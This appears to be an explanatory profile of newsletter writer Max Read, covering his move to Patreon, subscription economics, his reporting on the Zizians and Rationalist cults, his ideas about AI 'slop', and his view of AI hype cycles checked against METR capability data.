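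Seven months earlier, Read had been considering two rival newsletter services, Ghost and Beehiiv, and had assumed that switching to either would mean doing his own marketing. Patreon offered another way to find readers. Two weeks before his announcement, it had expanded its own system for recommending creators' work, which it said was helping to bring them more than a million new members a month, according to Axios' *Patreon expands access to discovery network to grow creators' paid audiences* (2026). That figure covers all of Patreon and includes members who pay nothing, so it is a poor guide to what one newsletter can expect.

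The move also took away part of Read's freedom to leave. On Substack, payments run through the writer's own Stripe account, so a writer who leaves can take most paying subscribers along. Owens points out in *Patreon strikes back* that this is impossible on Patreon. In October 2025, Read had counted himself lucky that he could download his list and walk away at any time. If Patreon's recommendations dry up as Substack's seemed to, it will be harder for him to leave.

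### Subscriptions and advertising

Gawker and Select All earned money from page views, whether or not readers liked what they saw, while Read Max earns money from subscriptions. In the newsletter's first year, Read's most viewed post, about mysterious text messages from wrong numbers, had 289,760 views and brought in nine paying subscribers. A list of 1990s thrillers had 110,561 views and brought in 39. The list earned Read over four times as much in subscriptions, though an advertiser would have valued the text-message post at more than twice as much.

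Relying on subscribers is safer in one respect than relying on advertisers. GamerGate's supporters could frighten Gawker by writing to a few advertisers, but no single reader provides more than a tiny fraction of Read's income, and the people who dislike him mostly aren't paying. Read also prefers writing for subscribers. He had spent most of his career writing for huge audiences from Facebook, Twitter and Google, who were anywhere from indifferent to "actively hostile", and he found it moving that 900 people would pay to read him.

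Even with subscriptions, Read still has to chase attention, because his free essays must spread before anyone will pay. Subscribers are also paying partly for his enthusiasm, which is a problem when he loses it. In October 2025 he wrote that AI and Trump had merged into a single dull story and that he found it increasingly hard to take an interest in either. Two of his favourite posts that year were about a style of folk-pop and the Nissan Sentra in the film *One Battle After Another*. Readers responded warmly, he said, but neither was a great success.

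## How Read came to write about AI and what he has argued

In October 2022, Read listed the ten most viewed posts of his newsletter's first year, and only one was about AI. "Loab: an AI horror story", about a frightening woman who kept appearing in an artist's computer-generated pictures, came ninth with 20,797 views. A piece on celebrities and NFTs, the tradable digital certificates then popular, had seven times as many views, and an explainer on web3 had twice as many.

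By October 2025, AI figured in half of Read's top ten posts for the year: "The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults", two posts on AI art, one on AI as a "normal" technology and one on Elara Voss, a name chatbots often give characters in their stories. The comparison with the first list is rough because he ranked that one by views and this one by new subscribers. It also makes AI look more popular than it was. The five posts brought in 1,314 people, nearly half of the list's new subscribers, but 682 of them came from the Zizians post, which is more about a violent splinter group than about technology. The other four together brought in only slightly more than "Soy Right ascendant", a post on politics.

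Much of the change was due to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than two months after the first list. But Read had been writing about fake audiences and online scams for years, and he treated AI partly as the next example of them. In CJR's *Q&A* (2025), he said he would like a prominent believer in AI to explain why it would transform the world when crypto had not.

### The Zizians

Read published his post on the Zizians at the end of January 2025, days after a Border Patrol agent died in a shootout in Vermont. The two people in the car were an American computer science student and a German programmer with a valid visa, though right-wing accounts on Twitter blamed an illegal immigrant. A blogger recognised the programmer as a fan of Ziz, a writer well known among Rationalists, and Read spent a week on obscure forums working out what that meant.

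Read uses "Rationalism" for a loose community that believes people can and should train their reasoning to get better results in life. In practice, he says, its members try mental tricks for thinking more clearly, and they try to live by the conclusions they reach through abstract arguments. The best-known conclusion is that a godlike AI is coming, so the best use of one's life is to make sure it respects human morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who holds roughly this view, founded the movement's main forum, LessWrong, and a research institute on AI safety. A sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), runs workshops.

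Ziz was a computer engineer who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2016, hoping to work on AI safety. By 2019 she had turned against the movement's institutions after someone senior at CFAR told her that she would probably do the cause more harm than good. She argued on her blog that any creature that might be sentient deserves human rights, and that the two halves of a brain are separate people. That November, she and three others in Guy Fawkes masks blocked the entrance to a CFAR reunion, and police arrested them.

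In November 2022, days before the police were due to evict several of Ziz's associates from a property in California, one of them stabbed the landlord with a sword, by Read's account, and the landlord shot two of them, one fatally. Someone then killed a Pennsylvania couple whose daughter was a friend of Ziz. Police there arrested Ziz for obstruction and disorderly conduct, and released her in 2023. In January 2025, three days before the Vermont shootout in which the German programmer also died, someone stabbed the landlord to death. Police arrested a 22-year-old data scientist over the landlord's death. Read reported arrests and suspicions, but no convictions for any of the killings. In August 2025, Ozy Brennan still called the landlord's death an alleged murder in *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, an article for the magazine Asterisk.

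Read's opening overstates the record by connecting the group to "at least six murders". Two of the six people killed in his own account were Ziz's associates, one shot by the landlord and the other killed in the Vermont gunfight. Brennan's phrase, "six violent deaths", is more accurate.

Read thinks the Rationalist movement produces cults because it trains people to be easily recruited. He quotes LessWrong's description of its ideal member, who changes their mind when they hear a compelling argument and isn't afraid of weird conclusions. Each trait is good, he says, but someone with all of them is "endlessly persuadable by sophistry", because they have given up the ordinary defence of dismissing an argument, without rebutting it, because it sounds nuts. Read therefore places Rationalism closer to Scientology and the other Californian self-improvement schemes of the 1960s than to the Enlightenment.

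Brennan belongs to the movement and interviewed ten people who had been close to its stranger groups. The article supports Read's main point, that ideas caused much of the harm. Most of Brennan's interviewees blamed the groups' beliefs, though academics often treat a cult's beliefs as secondary to threats, isolation and lack of sleep. Brennan thinks the Zizians turned violent because they accepted a version of decision theory, the study of rational choice, in which the right response to a threat is always to escalate. Read had seen a similar claim on a website warning people about Ziz but couldn't find it in her own writing. The man accused of murdering the landlord seems to have known Ziz mainly through her blog, so her personal control over him is an unlikely explanation. Brennan admits to speculating here, since the Zizians have no former members to interview.

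Read's theory doesn't explain why most Rationalist groups are harmless, though they draw on the same persuadable people. Brennan's explanation is that groups go wrong when they cut themselves off and talk endlessly about their own members' minds. People with no money or family to fall back on find it hardest to leave such groups. One man was depressed and unemployed when he joined an early shared house, where he believed that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed. He learned to program and got better. At Leverage Research, an organisation whose staff came to believe in demons, teams with a practical goal, such as launching a cryptocurrency, did better than teams that spent ten hours at a time analysing one another.

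Someone who dismisses whatever sounds nuts, which is Read's defence, might also have dismissed the Rationalists' early views on COVID-19 and AI. Brennan points out that they were right about COVID-19 while others were still saying that masks didn't work, and that they were among the first to warn about AI. Neither writer shows that Rationalists form more abusive groups than other people do, and one of Brennan's interviewees suspected that they are just "more interestingly dysfunctional".

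### Slop

In *Drowning in Slop* (2024), a feature for New York magazine, Read described slop as "low-rent, scammy garbage generated by artificial intelligence". He began with Neil Clarke, the founder of the science fiction magazine Clarkesworld. In late 2022, Clarke noticed that submissions were rising quickly and that dozens of them told the same story, which skipped over how its three scientists saved the Earth from environmental collapse. ChatGPT had written the stories, and some people had left their prompts in the text.

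New York's owner, Vox Media, had a deal to license its articles to OpenAI, and Read asked to be left out of it when he wrote that feature. He told CJR that Vox's lawyers refused and wouldn't say what OpenAI would use his work for. He signed because he needed the money. He roughly estimated that the article was worth between $5 and $50 to OpenAI.

In "People prefer A.I. art because people prefer bad art", Read discussed a study in which participants rated an AI-generated poem above poems by Shakespeare, T.S. Eliot and Emily Dickinson. He called the AI poem cloying and shallow, and wasn't surprised that it won: "By definition, people 'prefer' kitsch to art." The researchers, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery, had a simpler explanation, which was that the AI poems were easier to understand. Their explanation is better because further experiments could prove it wrong, whereas a claim that is true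 by definition doesn't explain these readers' preferences. In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, Frank Lantz seems to be referring to the same essay when he summarizes its argument as being that most people have bad taste. Lantz thinks it is reasonable to want nice pictures without having to study their context.

Read has also discussed evidence that complicates the idea that readers simply prefer kitsch. In a passage quoted in Belshaw's *How long before run-on sentences are preferred to em-dashes?*, Read says that most people can tell AI and human text apart but can't say which is which. When researchers label the excerpts, readers prefer the one labeled human, even if AI wrote it.

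After Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025, Read proposed a definition that doesn't require AI. In *What is "slop," exactly?*, he defines slop as anything so fully optimised for its market that it has lost its character, such as crossover SUVs and formulaic film scripts. Chatbots fit the definition because of how companies train them. Human reviewers grade a model's answers, and the company adjusts the model to produce more answers like those they graded highly. Reviewers tend to reward safe, immediately pleasing answers, so the model becomes bland.

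Read saw a problem with his definition of slop. Nobody minds that hammers are much the same, but sameness is a fault in a novel because readers want variety. The definition therefore needs to account for what people want from a thing, which optimisation alone can't do. He kept it because it directed attention to how people consume slop. He also suggested that generative AI might be a product of a culture of slop rather than its cause.

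He applied this idea to his own trade in the spring of 2026, after several scandals over journalists and novelists using AI. *Is ubiquitous A.I. writing "inevitable"?* describes an editor at Fortune who had published more than 600 stories since the previous July, many of them with AI's help, and Alex Heath, an independent reporter who has an AI agent write first drafts from his notes and then revises them with it for up to half an hour. Read saw nothing new in this. Newspapers once had rewrite desks that turned reporters' notes into articles, and bloggers had been producing hasty, inaccurate copy for as long as he had been in the business. Online media rewarded speed and volume long before ChatGPT, so he thought widespread AI text was inevitable in the way that Facebook's fake news pages were.

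This is a useful correction for anyone who wants to fix the problem by banning a tool. But it fits Clarke's experience poorly. Clarkesworld is an edited magazine that had been open for sixteen years before machine-written stories flooded it. The difference in late 2022 was that the cost of producing a story fell to almost nothing. A reader made the same objection in a comment on the essay, saying that the ability to produce "infinite bullshit for zero marginal cost" was hardly a continuation of the past.

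### Cycles of hype

Read often writes about what people say about AI rather than the technology itself. *The AI backlash backlash*, published in March 2025, describes a first wave of excitement that lasted through most of 2023, when people on Twitter predicted that AI would wipe out a large share of office jobs within two years. That didn't happen, many early products were useless, and a backlash followed. By early 2025, prominent columnists such as Ezra Klein and Kevin Roose of The New York Times were pushing back, telling sceptics that they were in denial.

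Read partly agreed with them. He used AI to transcribe audio and find words on the tip of his tongue, and he thought chatbots had become much more reliable since 2022. He also hoped that AI would seem less mysterious as people used it and learned its limits. But he distrusted the excitement over "deep research" tools, which search the web and write long reports, because he thought the reports' authoritative format disguised their errors. He wrote that there was growing evidence that the models were improving more slowly.

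Read asked journalists to stop using the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. He argued that it has no agreed test and that people use it for anything from the apocalypse to a good new chatbot. One of the few checkable definitions came from a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, which defined it as a system capable of earning about $100 billion in profits. Because the contract let OpenAI end the partnership once it reached AGI, Read told CJR, reporters who treated the idea as real were doing OpenAI's chief executive a favour. His deeper objection was that the term makes a gradual process sound like a single day of reckoning. He preferred to compare AI to the printing press, as a new way of storing and searching human knowledge.

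That August, OpenAI released GPT-5, and many users were bored or annoyed. Two Princeton researchers, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had argued in the spring that AI was a "normal" technology which people could control without drastic measures. In *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*, Read used their word in a darker sense. Some users mourned the previous model as a lost friend or partner, and he compared their distress to the complaints that follow whenever Facebook changes its design. Reuters had just published internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, which Meta said it was revising. Read considered this normal for Silicon Valley, where companies make people dependent on a product and then charge for it or sell advertising. He had blamed the platforms before, but this time he could point to a specific product and rule.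 His argument works well for companion chatbots but barely covers AI that people use to get a job done.

By October 2025, Read was bored with the subject and felt that AI and the Trump administration were both heading for "a cruel and inevitable collapse". Four months later he was enthusiastic again. He had tried Claude Code and Cowork, two Anthropic tools that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer from written instructions. Though he had no real coding ability, he got one of them to build a widget that assembles his weekly recommendations post. The widget saves him only about ten minutes a week, but he wrote in *A.I.'s pandemic moment* that it made a long list of neglected ideas suddenly seem possible. He called the tools the first widely noticed products of their kind whose most obvious use was something other than making slop.

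The title refers to a viral essay by the entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who compared the moment to February 2020, just before COVID-19 upended ordinary life. Read declined to address the essay's substance and instead placed it in a series of short "epicycles" of excitement and disappointment within the long boom that began with ChatGPT. In his account, the first covered the hype of 2023 and the backlash, and the second began in early 2025 and hit bottom with GPT-5. The agents had now brought a third close to its peak.

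Read thought each swing in opinion about AI was smaller than the last, with fewer people expecting a sudden singularity and fewer dismissing AI as a scam. He said he had always hated the hope for a crash that would expose AI, though his reference in October to an "inevitable collapse" had sounded similar. He now expected neither a singularity nor such a crash. He thought AI might turn out to be more like deindustrialisation, a change lasting decades whose clearest effects were social and political. Anyone watching only the headline economic figures could have missed it.

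### The forecast for AI agents

Read also predicted that the excitement over agents would probably "bottom out later this year or early next", as people got used to them and discovered their practical limits through long use. As of the start of December 2026, that period has some months left.

Evidence from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, goes against the reason he gave. Its November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, covers the length of task that models can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025, when Read wrote that progress seemed to be slowing, that length was about an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and the length is doubling about every 3.6 months, so he was wrong about the slowdown. The result does not settle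 his forecast, though, because it measures ability rather than enthusiasm. METR's tasks are also largely software problems, and a tool that fails half the time on long jobs may still disappoint an office that relies on it.

Falling share prices give Read only limited support, because they reflect what investors expect companies to earn, and a company can overspend on a technology that works. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5 percent, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, and 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. Doubts about returns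 could partly reflect disappointment with agents, but the other two worries have nothing to do with users growing bored. If Read's trough comes, it should show up in how much people use the agents and how they talk about them.

METR's figures are a bigger problem for his pendulum. At the current rate, task length grows about tenfold in a year, so 27 hours would become roughly 270, or nearly seven working weeks. If the doubling time slowed to a year, it would be 54 hours. These outcomes would affect people who work at computers very differently, and opinion could settle long before anyone knows which to expect. The comparison with deindustrialisation holds either way, since offices may change slowly even if the software improves quickly. But Read gave no date or sign by which readers could tell that the comparison was wrong.
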